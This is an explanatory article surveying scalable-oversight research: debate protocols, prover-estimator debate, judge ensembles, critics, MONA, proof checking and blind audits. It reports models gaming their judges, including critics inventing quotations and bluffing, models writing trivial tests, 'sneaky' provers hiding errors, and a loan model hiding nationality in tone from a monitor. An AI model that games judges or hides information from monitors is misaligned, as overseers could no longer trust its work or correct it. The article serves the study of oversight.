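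Some questions favor one side without any stalling. For example, a bridge might be safe only if all 20 of its bolts are sound. The judge starts out giving each bolt an even chance of being sound, and each side may reveal ten facts. The honest debater shows that ten bolts are sound, and the opponent talks about something else. With ten bolts still unknown, the judge puts the chance that the bridge is safe at about 0.1%. In general, the truth wins in this model if the answer depends on no more facts than each side may reveal. If it depends on even one more, the judge can end up as wrong as possible.

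In all these cases, the honest debater knows the answer to every objection and needs only more time, but more time would hardly help against an obfuscated argument.

Kovařík and Carey also suggest that if swapping the order in which the debaters speak changes the result a great deal, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. The order makes no difference when the facts are independent pieces of evidence for and against, as they roughly are when someone chooses a car. The model is pessimistic in one respect, because its judge ignores that debaters select their evidence. A real judge might grow suspicious of a debater who keeps raising alarming points and never returns to any of them.

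### Betting on where the error is

In ordinary debate, the honest side has to find the flaw. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, requires it only to give sensible odds. One AI, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, assigns probabilities:

1. The prover says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives the probability that it is. The prover earns a small first reward, which is larger on average the more the estimator agrees.
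2. The prover breaks the claim into smaller claims that together settle it.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The protocol works out what these probabilities imply for the larger claim and compares that with the estimator's earlier figure. The prover has to say whether the earlier figure was too high, too low or about right, and gains or loses by the size of the discrepancy.
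5. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and the process repeats from the second step.
6. When a claim is simple enough, a person judges it directly, and the prover and estimator settle the last bet against that verdict.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. If the estimator gives a claim a 30% chance and the person finds it true, a prover who said "too low" gains 0.7, and one who said "too high" loses 0.7. The stakes rise each round, so the loss from being caught late exceeds all the earlier gains.

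The lie about factors no longer gives the prover an advantage. The estimator labels the main claim false and assigns each of the 1,000 ranges a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. These estimates are consistent because exactly one range could contain a factor. The prover then picks a range and bets that 99.9% is too low. If a person could check that range, the prover would gain 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and lose 0.999 in the other, for an average of zero. The prover could expect a gain only if it could identify where the factor is.

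The estimator can use the same tactic against a true claim. Suppose an honest proof has 100 steps, all of them necessary. The estimator gives each step a 1% chance of being wrong and says that no two are wrong together. These estimates would imply that exactly one step is wrong, so the proof fails. The prover knows that every step is right, but can show that the estimator is off by only one percentage point on any of them.

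Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need honest arguments to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if the probability of a wrong conclusion is at most ρ × ε whenever the probability of error in each smaller claim is at most ε. The proof with 100 necessary steps has ρ = 100. Their example of a stable argument is a review in which two thirds of the studies find that a drug works. With 12 studies, eight support the drug, and the majority disappears if two of those eight are worthless. If the estimator doubts two of the eight at random, each has a one-in-four chance of being doubted, and the conclusion always fails, so ρ = 4.

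They then prove two results. If an honest prover can find a stable way to split the claim, and can answer every smaller claim that comes up, its average reward is at least

1 / ρ^(d+1)

where d is the number of times the debate splits a claim. For any prover, there is also an estimator that holds the average reward to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. Giving right answers therefore earns the most. The second result doesn't require stability, so an estimator can beat obfuscated arguments too.

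The rewards can be tiny. With ρ = 4 and three levels of splitting, an honest prover is guaranteed a reward of only 1/256, and a prover that is right half the time gets about half of that. With ρ = 100, the honest prover's guaranteed reward drops to one hundred-millionth, and the difference between the two provers would have almost no effect on training.

In prover-estimator debate, an argument that depends on every one of its many steps tends to lose, whether it is true or false. This is safe, but the protocol doesn't distinguish an honest long proof from an obfuscated one, which was the difficulty Barnes and Christiano described. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply computer-checked proofs for the mathematical parts and use prover-estimator debate for looser evidence.

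The guarantees hold on average over many questions, not in every debate. The earlier version of the paper contained an error in its main theorem, which the 2026 version corrects by defining stability differently. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists that needs a moderate amount of computing power. The procedure it uses to construct that estimator requires the true answers, so nobody could use the procedure in practice. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always faces a well-trained opponent.

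### What a safety case would still need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by inventing results. The AI would work for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection, and the company would reset everything after each session.

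They argue that debate training makes the AI very good at debate, and that an AI this good at debate is dishonest in only a small share of cases. They also argue that continued training during use keeps that share small, and that the restrictions on the AI prevent a few dishonest answers from causing a disaster.

Much of the support for this is missing. The people who judge the simplest claims have to be right often enough, and the debate has to be immune to obfuscated arguments. To meet the second requirement, Buhl and colleagues rely on prover-estimator debate, which depends on the existence of stable arguments.

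A safety argument based on debate also needs assurance that the debaters aren't holding back. A debater might know a strong counterargument but never try it, and then training can't reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to rule this out. One of their ideas is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's rewards hardly fall, both were probably already playing close to their best. They conclude that nobody can yet make a strong safety argument of this kind.

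### Debates between untrained debaters

Early experiments tested only whether hearing a debate makes a judge more accurate. Kenton and colleagues summarize the first of these experiments, in which people debated questions from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension dataset that Wen and colleagues also used. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns didn't significantly help the judges. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debates between skilled people did help, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not.

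Khan and colleagues (2024) got good results with language models as debaters. As in the experiments by Michael and colleagues, the judge could not see the passage and depended on the debaters to quote it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested weak judges on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. In tasks where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, debate had weak effects or none. Debate therefore probably succeeded with hidden passages in large part because the debaters supplied missing information. That information is useful to a judge with a partial view, but the results don't show that debate helps a judge who has all the facts and can't follow them.

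*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested judges in that second position. A strong model answered a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a copy of it acted as critic, free to agree or disagree with the answer. A weaker model then decided whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the first model defended its answer with no critic. The table gives the change in the judge's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognizing right answers and wrong ones.

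| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two smallest changes could be due to chance, and the first gain shrank to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. In the three pairs where the critic helped, the judge accepted fewer wrong answers, which is the kind of error that matters most for training. Its false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while it rejected about as many right answers as before.

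The pairs that gained differed from those that did not in whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and in whether the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once a critic had spoken. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), by the same researchers, adds a test on mathematics and describes the condition for a gain as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

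Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds made no difference. These exchanges never broke an argument into smaller and smaller claims, so they could not have run into the problem that Barnes and Christiano found, and nobody had trained the models to win. Elasky and colleagues cite a finding by Saunders and colleagues that larger models are better critics but also write answers that are harder to criticize. Whether debate gets easier or harder to judge as models improve depends on which of these two effects grows faster.

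### What debaters learn when winning is rewarded

Training rewards debaters for persuading the judge, so it could make their arguments clearer or more confusing. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models by having them debate copies of themselves on QuALITY questions. Judges became more accurate as the debaters improved, which an earlier attempt at training debaters had not shown. The researchers assigned the sides, so debaters had to defend a wrong answer half of the time. The experiment therefore tested whether skilled debate helps the judge, not whether debaters learn to give right answers.

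Kenton and colleagues (2026) tested that second question by adding a critic to their competition mathematics experiment, in which the model had learned to impersonate its judge. One copy of the model wrote a solution, another wrote a short critique, and the judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

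The critic raised peak accuracy on new problems by about two percentage points, to 74.7%, which closed nearly half the gap to a model rewarded for correct answers. The gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of declining as it did without a critic, and the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. This stability matters because a developer without gold labels would not know when to stop training.

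In early trials with no limit on length, the critic exploited the judge's preference for long critiques. Its critiques grew much longer, and it won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. They think training for debate leads models to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it.

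Even under the limit, the critic seldom conceded that a solution was correct by the end of training, although it had been instructed to confirm correct solutions. It often persuaded the judge by pointing out steps that the solver had skipped, but rarely by quibbling about the wording of the problem. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting its verdict to 50 words, the critic began to bluff. It easily swayed the judge by inventing quotations from the solution and putting its accusations in bold type and capitals. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge, though the solver also began using capitals and accusations.

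None of these tricks is an obfuscated argument. Anyone can expose an invented quotation by checking the solution, and a judge's preference for long text is a bias, not a sign that the text is too complex to follow. But the critic had at most 150 words and the debate at most one reply, which left no room for a chain of a thousand plausible claims. The experiment shows that trained debaters find and exploit a judge's weaknesses, but it can't show whether they would use obfuscated arguments if they had the space.

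Other recent results are mixed. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) ran similar training with a different model and easier problems. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to raise spurious objections, and the judge's verdicts got worse. Gould and colleagues (2026) picked the best of many samples instead of training. They found that adding a critic helped but optimizing it added little. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary tests that a critic that did not learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic.

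In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested prover-estimator debate by training Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on QuALITY questions, with larger commercial models as the final judge. The estimator's probabilities never became reliably more accurate, and in the published sample debate they stayed close to 50%. The smallest prover hardly changed during training, and the larger ones earned rewards near zero.

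Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that work in theory don't necessarily produce the intended behavior under ordinary training. Their evidence only weakly supports this, because the provers often broke claims into pieces that had little to do with each other, and models of the size tested may be unable to play the game. Guan and Hou also kept the debates shallow and didn't measure obfuscation.

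A side experiment by Kenton and colleagues addresses the question more directly. They froze a set of solutions and used gold labels to train the critic on two tasks. It learned to say accurately whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when it had to persuade the judge of the true verdict. If the solutions were obfuscated, one would expect the critic to recognize wrong answers but fail to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect a simpler cause, that the judge was hard to sway with any argument or that its votes were too random to learn from.

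Researchers could help tell these explanations apart by asking the critic to name the first wrong step and comparing its answer with a checked solution. If the critic finds the step but still loses, the judge is poor. If it detects that the answer is wrong but can't find the step, the flaw is hidden. If the second case became more common on the same problems as the solver trained, that would be direct evidence that debate training favors obscure arguments.

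## How can training stop rewarding what is hard to judge?

Debate is one of several ways to stop rewarding an agent for errors its judge can't catch. Most of these methods need information beyond the judge's verdicts. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove why this is true of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model for passing automatic checks such as tests for code. They consider a fixed judge that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones.

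Suppose this judge accepts both long and short answers to a problem, but only one kind is right. The verdicts are the same whichever kind that is, so the training and every record of it are the same too. Any adjustment that makes wrong answers rarer if the long ones are right makes right answers rarer if the short ones are right. No correction based only on the training record can therefore guarantee fewer accepted errors without giving up right answers. This limit applies to the common practice of penalizing an agent for moving too far from its original behaviour.

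The proof rules out guarantees, but a developer can still make a good guess. For example, they may assume that long answers are more often wrong and penalize them. This helps only if the assumption is true.

### Averaging several judges

If several judges score each answer and the developer averages the scores, an answer can't win by fooling only one of them. Some developers also subtract a penalty when the judges disagree, because disagreement suggests that the score is uncertain.

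Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse how much this helps. If J judges have errors with the same variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, then

variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

If the judges' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), averaging four judges reduces the variance to a quarter of a single judge's. If ρ is 0.5, four judges reduce it only to 62.5%, and a thousand judges only to about 50%. Adding judges averages out the errors each makes separately, but not the errors they all share.

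In a test with reward models from several families, four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones. By the formula, their errors had a correlation of about 0.56, and at that correlation no number of similar judges would be worth more than 1.8 independent ones. Afrin and Shihab give an upper limit on how much the best-scored answer is overrated, on average. If the errors follow a bell curve, this limit is proportional to the square root of their variance. Four independent judges would therefore halve the limit, but four judges worth 1.5 independent ones lower it by only 18%.

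A penalty for disagreement doesn't solve this, because disagreement reflects only the errors that judges don't share. Suppose three judges all score a wrong answer 9 because they like its confident tone, and score a right but unusual answer 6, 8 and 10. The wrong answer's average is one point higher, and a penalty for disagreement widens the gap. The scores alone don't show the mistake either, because three 9s could mean that the answer deserves a 9, or that it deserves a 5 and all three judges overrate it.

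Afrin and Shihab compared ways of combining five judges on 120 school mathematics problems, with 32 answers to each from a small model. At least one answer was right for 44 of the problems. The plain average picked a right answer for 12 problems, the average with a penalty for uncertainty for 13, and the best single judge for 9, but these differences could be due to chance. Across all possible panels, averaging five judges instead of using one gave about three more right answers per hundred problems.

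Earlier studies that Afrin and Shihab summarize support the same conclusion. Coste and colleagues (2024) found that panels of reward models often reduce exploitation. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that panels work better when their members differ before they learn from human ratings, but that every member still shares some faults. An agent trained against a panel can still gain from those faults. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, for example, invented refusals fooled several different AI judges.

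### Training for answers that a weak judge can check

Developers can also reward the agent for being easy to check, because rewarding only correct answers can make its work harder to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics and rewarded only the right final answer. Its solutions became longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible even though the answers were still right. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when checking these solutions as when checking less optimized ones.

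The model gained nothing by confusing anyone, because a program compared its final answer with the known one. As with the tangled code in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the reward didn't depend on clarity, so training did nothing to preserve it.

Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model, which they call the prover, together with a much smaller model, the verifier. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Each round had these steps:

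1. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
2. In half of its attempts, the prover had a "helpful" role and earned reward for right solutions that convinced the verifier.
3. In the other half, it had a "sneaky" role and earned reward for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier.
4. The new solutions went into the training data for the next verifier, so old tricks stopped working.

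In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. An early sneaky solution multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. A later one made Shawna five times as old as Aliya, or 15, then did the rest of the arithmetic correctly and got 75. A reader could find that mistake only by comparing the solution with the problem.

Kirchner and colleagues hired 75 people to test whether solutions that were clear to a small model were also clear to people, giving them 45 seconds to judge each one. They left out four people whose verdicts were no better than chance and collected almost 16,000 judgments. People judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, people judged these solutions about as well as those from before the training, and the model was solving many more problems.

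This clarity came with lower accuracy, which Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The model improved only half as much as it had when trained on right answers alone. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put its accuracy at 60% with the training for clarity and 80% without it.

An agent trained in this way can still be rewarded for errors that its verifier misses. Attackers trained separately could fool the main verifier until the fourth round. After the first round, none fooled verifiers with ten times the computing power, though the researchers stopped each attack at 8,000 training steps. But a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds, and training with one ten times smaller than the main verifier led to gibberish. A developer therefore has to find a suitable gap in ability between prover and verifier,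 and also needs gold labels.

The training also produces a model that is good at hiding mistakes. In a flawed pilot study, people became worse at judging the sneaky solutions over the training rounds. The ten participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by splitting the work between two models. The solver learned only to get right answers. The translator learned to rewrite the solutions so that a small verifier could check them, and it lost reward if it changed the answer or made a wrong answer unusually convincing. The solver was right on 57.0% of test problems, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. The ordinary game reached only 22.3% in the same experiment, though Kim and Lee note that its prover couldn't reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of the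 gap. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

### When the right answer is complex

Penalizing complexity doesn't require a second model, but it also lowers the scores of correct answers that are complex. Similarly, a judge that discounts uncertain scores, in line with the selection formula, marks down correct but unfamiliar proofs as well as nonsensical ones.

Suppose a judge accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong short derivations. If short derivations are right 40% of the time, the judge approves 46% of them. Long derivations are right 60% of the time on one kind of problem and 40% on another, the same as short ones. The table shows what penalty on long derivations would make the agent write them only for the first kind of problem.

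| Share of wrong long derivations the judge accepts | Approval where long ones are right 60% of the time | Approval where they are right 40% of the time | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 70% | 24 to 34 points |
| 80% | 92% | 88% | 42 to 46 points |

If the penalty is too small, the agent writes long derivations for no benefit. If it is too large, the agent writes short derivations where long ones would be right more often, and loses 20 points of accuracy. A penalty of 30 points stops working if training makes wrong long derivations more convincing, which moves the agent from the first row to the second. The range of penalties that work also shrinks to less than half its width, and the developer needs gold labels to find it.

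Short answers are not always easier to check, either. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two weak models part of a stronger model's written reasoning and measured how often they then reached the right answer. The study compared 12 strong models on mathematics, science and logic questions. Gemma-3-12B's reasoning averaged 686 tokens and ranked seventh in how much it helped, while OpenReasoning-32B's averaged 5,716 tokens and ranked second, so a penalty on length would favour the less useful explanation.

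More accurate models tended to be slightly less helpful to weak models (correlation −0.39). The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked second to last in helpfulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the most accurate and ranked first, so a model can be both capable and easy to follow. The study compared finished models that developers had trained in different ways, so it can't establish that pursuing accuracy made models harder to follow.

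### Giving the judge a critic

A critic model makes complex work easier to judge by pointing out its flaws, so the agent doesn't have to simplify it. Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained language models to critique summaries. OpenAI reported that increasing the models' size improved their critiques more than their summaries. If the same holds for harder tasks, critics could keep up with the models whose work they check. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) applied the method to computer code.

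In the debate experiments, a critic helped some of the weak judges that Elasky and colleagues tested. A critic also kept accuracy from declining when Kenton and colleagues trained a model against its judge.

A judge can also question the agent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the right answer to a difficult science question and told to defend a wrong one. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which wasn't told about this instruction, could question it for up to 12 rounds. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs, and in 18 when Sonnet was also told that its judge was a smaller model and that it should keep its defence convincing. But Sonnet was following instructions and had not been trained against this judge. An agent that had been might fool it more often. A judge that rejected every answer would get a perfect score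 on this test, so the results are useful only alongside the judge's record on right answers.

An agent trained with a critic is still rewarded for errors that both the critic and the judge miss. Suppose a judge accepts 40 of 100 wrong answers, and a critic exposes 30 of those. The false positive rate falls from 40% to 10%, but the ten remaining wrong answers still earn full reward. If they share a feature, training can make that feature more common. Lyu and colleagues found that a fake answer spreads more readily the more often the judge accepts it. A critic therefore slows the spread of errors it sometimes catches, but not of those it never catches. The risk is greatest when the critic is a copy of the agent and has the same gaps in its knowledge.

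### Telling the model which judge it faces

Sometimes developers know what is wrong with their judge but can't get a better one. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing the judge to the model in each training example. The model can then learn that a certain kind of answer suits a certain kind of judge, rather than that the answer is good in general. When people use the finished model, its instructions describe a better judge than any used in training.

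In the main test of judge error, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. When the answer was wrong, the model always earned 1 point for rejecting it, but earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points for agreeing with it, depending on how suggestible the judge was. A label in each prompt gave the judge's suggestibility. After training, the label described a judge with no suggestibility, a level the model had never seen.

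| Training | Agreement with wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Labels in random order | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The result with random labels shows that the extra text alone didn't help. But the figures for correct labels are averages over nine runs, and the method failed in three of them. The method also had an easy pattern to extend, because catching a mistake already earned more reward than agreeing with it whenever the judge's suggestibility was below 1. Honesty was therefore the best strategy in many of the training examples.

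The other test had no such examples. Harris and colleagues trained a model on political articles with a progressive or conservative slant, labelled the slant, then asked for unbiased writing. An AI judge rated 64.8% of the results as even-handed, compared with 49.8% without labels. The model had scored 82.0% before it saw any slanted articles, so the labels prevented only part of the damage. The AI judge was closely related to the model that had written the articles, and Harris and colleagues treat the result as indicating only the direction of the effect.

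Labels help only with errors that a developer can describe. If nobody has noticed that raters overlook a kind of security flaw, no label will cover it, and the model can learn to produce that flaw for every judge. The method also deliberately trains a model to adjust its answers to a description of its judge, which Højmark and colleagues looked for as a warning sign. Such a model might behave well under the label "unbiased" but badly if other evidence suggests that its real judge is careless.

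### Letting a computer check the work

A proof checker accepts a long argument only if every step is valid, so an agent gains nothing by making its argument harder to follow. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, where a user writes a theorem and its proof as code and a small program called the kernel checks the code. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean removes much of the need for repeated manual checking.

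AI companies now use Lean for major results. OpenAI fully formulated its Navier–Stokes results in Lean, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes.

Lean's kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a person still has to read that statement to see whether it matches the conjecture in the title, and a mismatch produces "a theorem that is true and off target". For example, Lean treats 3 − 5 as 0 when both numbers are declared as natural numbers, so a familiar-looking formula may mean something else. noze also warns about the command "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof. A training program that rewarded any file Lean could process would therefore reward incomplete proofs.

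An agent that writes both the statement and the proof could gain by choosing a statement that is easier to prove than the one requested. The judge then has to compare a few lines of Lean with a sentence in English. This is usually much less work than reading the proof, but the agent can still earn reward from the judge's mistakes. The agent can't do this if the developer writes the statement.

Outside mathematics, automatic checks often test for less than developers want. Moya and colleagues describe models that had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. Their judge correctly checked whether an answer gave the right label for each example, but it checked nothing else, so the models often listed the labels instead of inferring the rule. Nobody can write a complete formal specification for a poem or a piece of medical advice.

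### Rewarding one step at a time

An agent that takes several actions can also influence what its judge will see later, as the odds-chess programs did when they kept positions complicated. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the reward for doing this. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action is reinforced by the rewards that come after it:

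value of an action = its reward now + all later rewards

With MONA, the later rewards no longer count. Instead, the judge predicts how useful the action will be:

value of an action = its reward now + the judge's approval of it

The agent can still work toward distant goals, because the judge approves of steps that lead there. But it has no incentive to prepare a trick whose reward comes later, unless the judge approves of the preparation.

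One test resembles the case of the robot hand that blocked its raters' view. An agent in a simple grid world has to push one of two boxes into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. If the agent blocks the camera with the first box, it can push both boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended.

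In another experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. A judge checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, for example ones that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests. With MONA and the same judge, the measured reward was lower but the programs were better. The reward for passing the tests no longer influenced how the model wrote them, so training no longer favored easy tests.

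In the third test, a model had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. After ordinary training, the model passed on the nationality through the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably although her income barely exceeded her expenses, but warned that an English teacher with the same figures had very little disposable income. A program that looked for mentions of nationality found none. After training with MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decisions.

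The experiment shows that training can produce messages a monitor can't read, but not that the monitor caused them. The researchers once reversed the monitor's reward by accident, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in the tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. Even so, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) advises caution about using monitors as a training signal, because an AI system could learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up.

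MONA works only if the approval doesn't depend on what happens next. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions of a fixed copy of the loan model, the agent learned to pass the nationality to that copy. A prediction market could have the same problem, since traders might notice the hidden signal, expect a high reward and bid up the agent's score.

This conflicts with the advice Liang and colleagues drew from their shopping experiment, where judges became harder to mislead after they saw the outcome of a purchase. Both can be right, because the shopping assistant misled customers about products within a conversation, while the loan model used one step to influence the next. Showing outcomes helps a judge recognize a false claim, but it also rewards any hidden plan that makes the outcome look good. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to judge steps in advance and use other methods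 against false claims.

MONA does not prevent tricks that fit into a single step. The programming model could still read its own tests and write a program that returned the expected answers. A long, confusing argument written in one step can also still win approval. Developers therefore need steps short enough to judge accurately, and a step short enough for a weak agent may be too long for a stronger one.

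MONA also prevents an agent from learning good strategies that nobody understands. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. A judge asked to approve that move in advance would probably have refused. Ordinary training could find it safely because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When the reward is less reliable, a strategy that nobody understands may be good or may only exploit the judge, and MONA gives up the good strategies to avoid the exploits. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against making that tradeoff for existing systems, because the harm that hidden bad strategies could do was still limited.

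## How could developers tell that a model is drifting toward its judge's errors?

Even with these methods, a model can earn reward for errors that its judge misses, and developers can't tell from its training scores how many there are. They have to compare the judge's verdicts with more accurate ones. One way is a blind audit, in which ordinary judges rate a mix of outputs from before and after training without knowing which are which.

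### Running a blind audit

1. Both versions of the model answer the same questions, which neither has seen in training.
2. The auditor gets a gold label for every answer from an answer key, thorough tests or experts with plenty of time.
3. Judges like those used in training rate the shuffled answers, with the usual time and tools.
4. The auditor compares the judges' false positive rates on the two sets of answers, and how often they reject right ones.

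Wen and colleagues did roughly this, but they also balanced right and wrong outputs in the sample and reweighted the results afterwards. Balancing helps when a model is usually right. If it is right 90% of the time, a random sample of 200 answers contains only about 20 wrong ones, too few to estimate the false positive rate reliably. The auditor can instead pick 100 right and 100 wrong answers, then weight the two groups 9 to 1 to estimate how often the judges would err in practice.

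Mistakes in the gold labels can look like mistakes by the judge. Suppose a judge accepts every right answer and 18% of wrong ones, both before and after training, but the gold labels mark 5% of right answers as wrong. Before training, the model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. The 30 mislabeled right answers are counted with the 400 wrong ones, and the judge's measured false positive rate is 24%. After training, the model gets 900 right. Now 45 mislabeled right answers are counted with only 100 wrong ones, and the measured rate is 43%. The audit would raise an alarm even though the model had only become more accurate.

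*Checking the Checkers* describes a study of loose programming tests in which only about half of the apparent false positives turned out, on inspection, to be wrong answers. An auditor should therefore recheck answers that the judge accepted and the gold label rejected.

If an AI judge supplies the gold labels, it should be equally accurate on both sets of answers being compared. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested this for Gemini 2.5 Pro, using answers from two models trained with different rewards. Gemini agreed with human experts on 88.4% of one model's answers and 87.9% of the other's, so its mistakes were unlikely to favour either model. Where no answer key exists, the result can depend on which judge is used as the reference. Afrin and Shihab compared two reference judges from different model families and found that the judges' scores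 had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended requests.

### Harder cases or more convincing answers?

A judge's false positive rate can rise because more of the model's wrong outputs are on hard cases, or because its wrong outputs have become more convincing at the same difficulty. In this example, both happen:

| | Share of wrong outputs, before → after | Share of them the judge accepts, before → after |
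|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 80% → 50% | 10% → 15% |
| Hard cases | 20% → 50% | 50% → 60% |
| All cases | | 18% → 37.5% |

To separate the two causes, first change the mix and keep the old acceptance rates. Half of the wrong outputs now pass at 10% and half at 50%, which gives 30%, a rise of 12 points. Then switch to the new rates, which adds another 7.5. Of the total rise of 19.5 points, 12 come from the move toward harder cases and 7.5 from more convincing outputs. In general,

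change = sum of (new share − old share) × old rate + sum of new share × (new rate − old rate)

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses the same two steps to explain why prediction programs do worse in new settings. The split depends on which step comes first. If the rates change first, the outputs account for 6 points and the move for 13.5. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky acknowledge that such splits are partly arbitrary. They add that old and new rates can be compared only on cases common to both periods, and they count the effect of new kinds of cases separately. The invented refusals in the experiment by Liu and colleagues would count as a new kind of case if the untrained model never wrote any, because they would have no old acceptance rate.

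A model's remaining mistakes can shift toward harder cases because the model has improved. Suppose it made 100 mistakes before training, 80 of them easy and 20 hard, and training corrected 60 of the easy ones. Half of the remaining 40 are hard, so the false positive rate rises from 18% to 30% even if the judge's rates stay the same. But the number of accepted mistakes falls from 18 to 12. With the higher acceptance rates in the table, it would still fall, to 15. An audit should therefore report both the false positive rate and the number of accepted mistakes per hundred questions. To learn whether a model prefers hard cases, developers have to let it choose among tasks or methods, then record all its choices, including those that led to right answers.

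Detecting the separate causes also takes more data than detecting the total rise. With 100 wrong outputs from each version, the total rise of 19.5 points would be about three times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. The rise from 10% to 15% on easy cases would be smaller than its standard error. An auditor would need about 350 easy wrong outputs from each version for that rise to be twice its standard error.

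Two categories may also be too few. The models that Williams and Carroll trained manipulated only the 2% of users who were vulnerable, so the manipulation could raise the overall error rate by at most 2 percentage points. The method in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* searches for badly affected groups, but an expert has to set the minimum group size, and a minimum of 5% would exclude a group as small as those users.

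### Measuring difficulty

The split is only meaningful if the auditor measures difficulty independently of the trained model. If "hard" means that the judge got the output wrong, every output that becomes more deceptive also counts as "harder", and the auditor can't separate the two causes.

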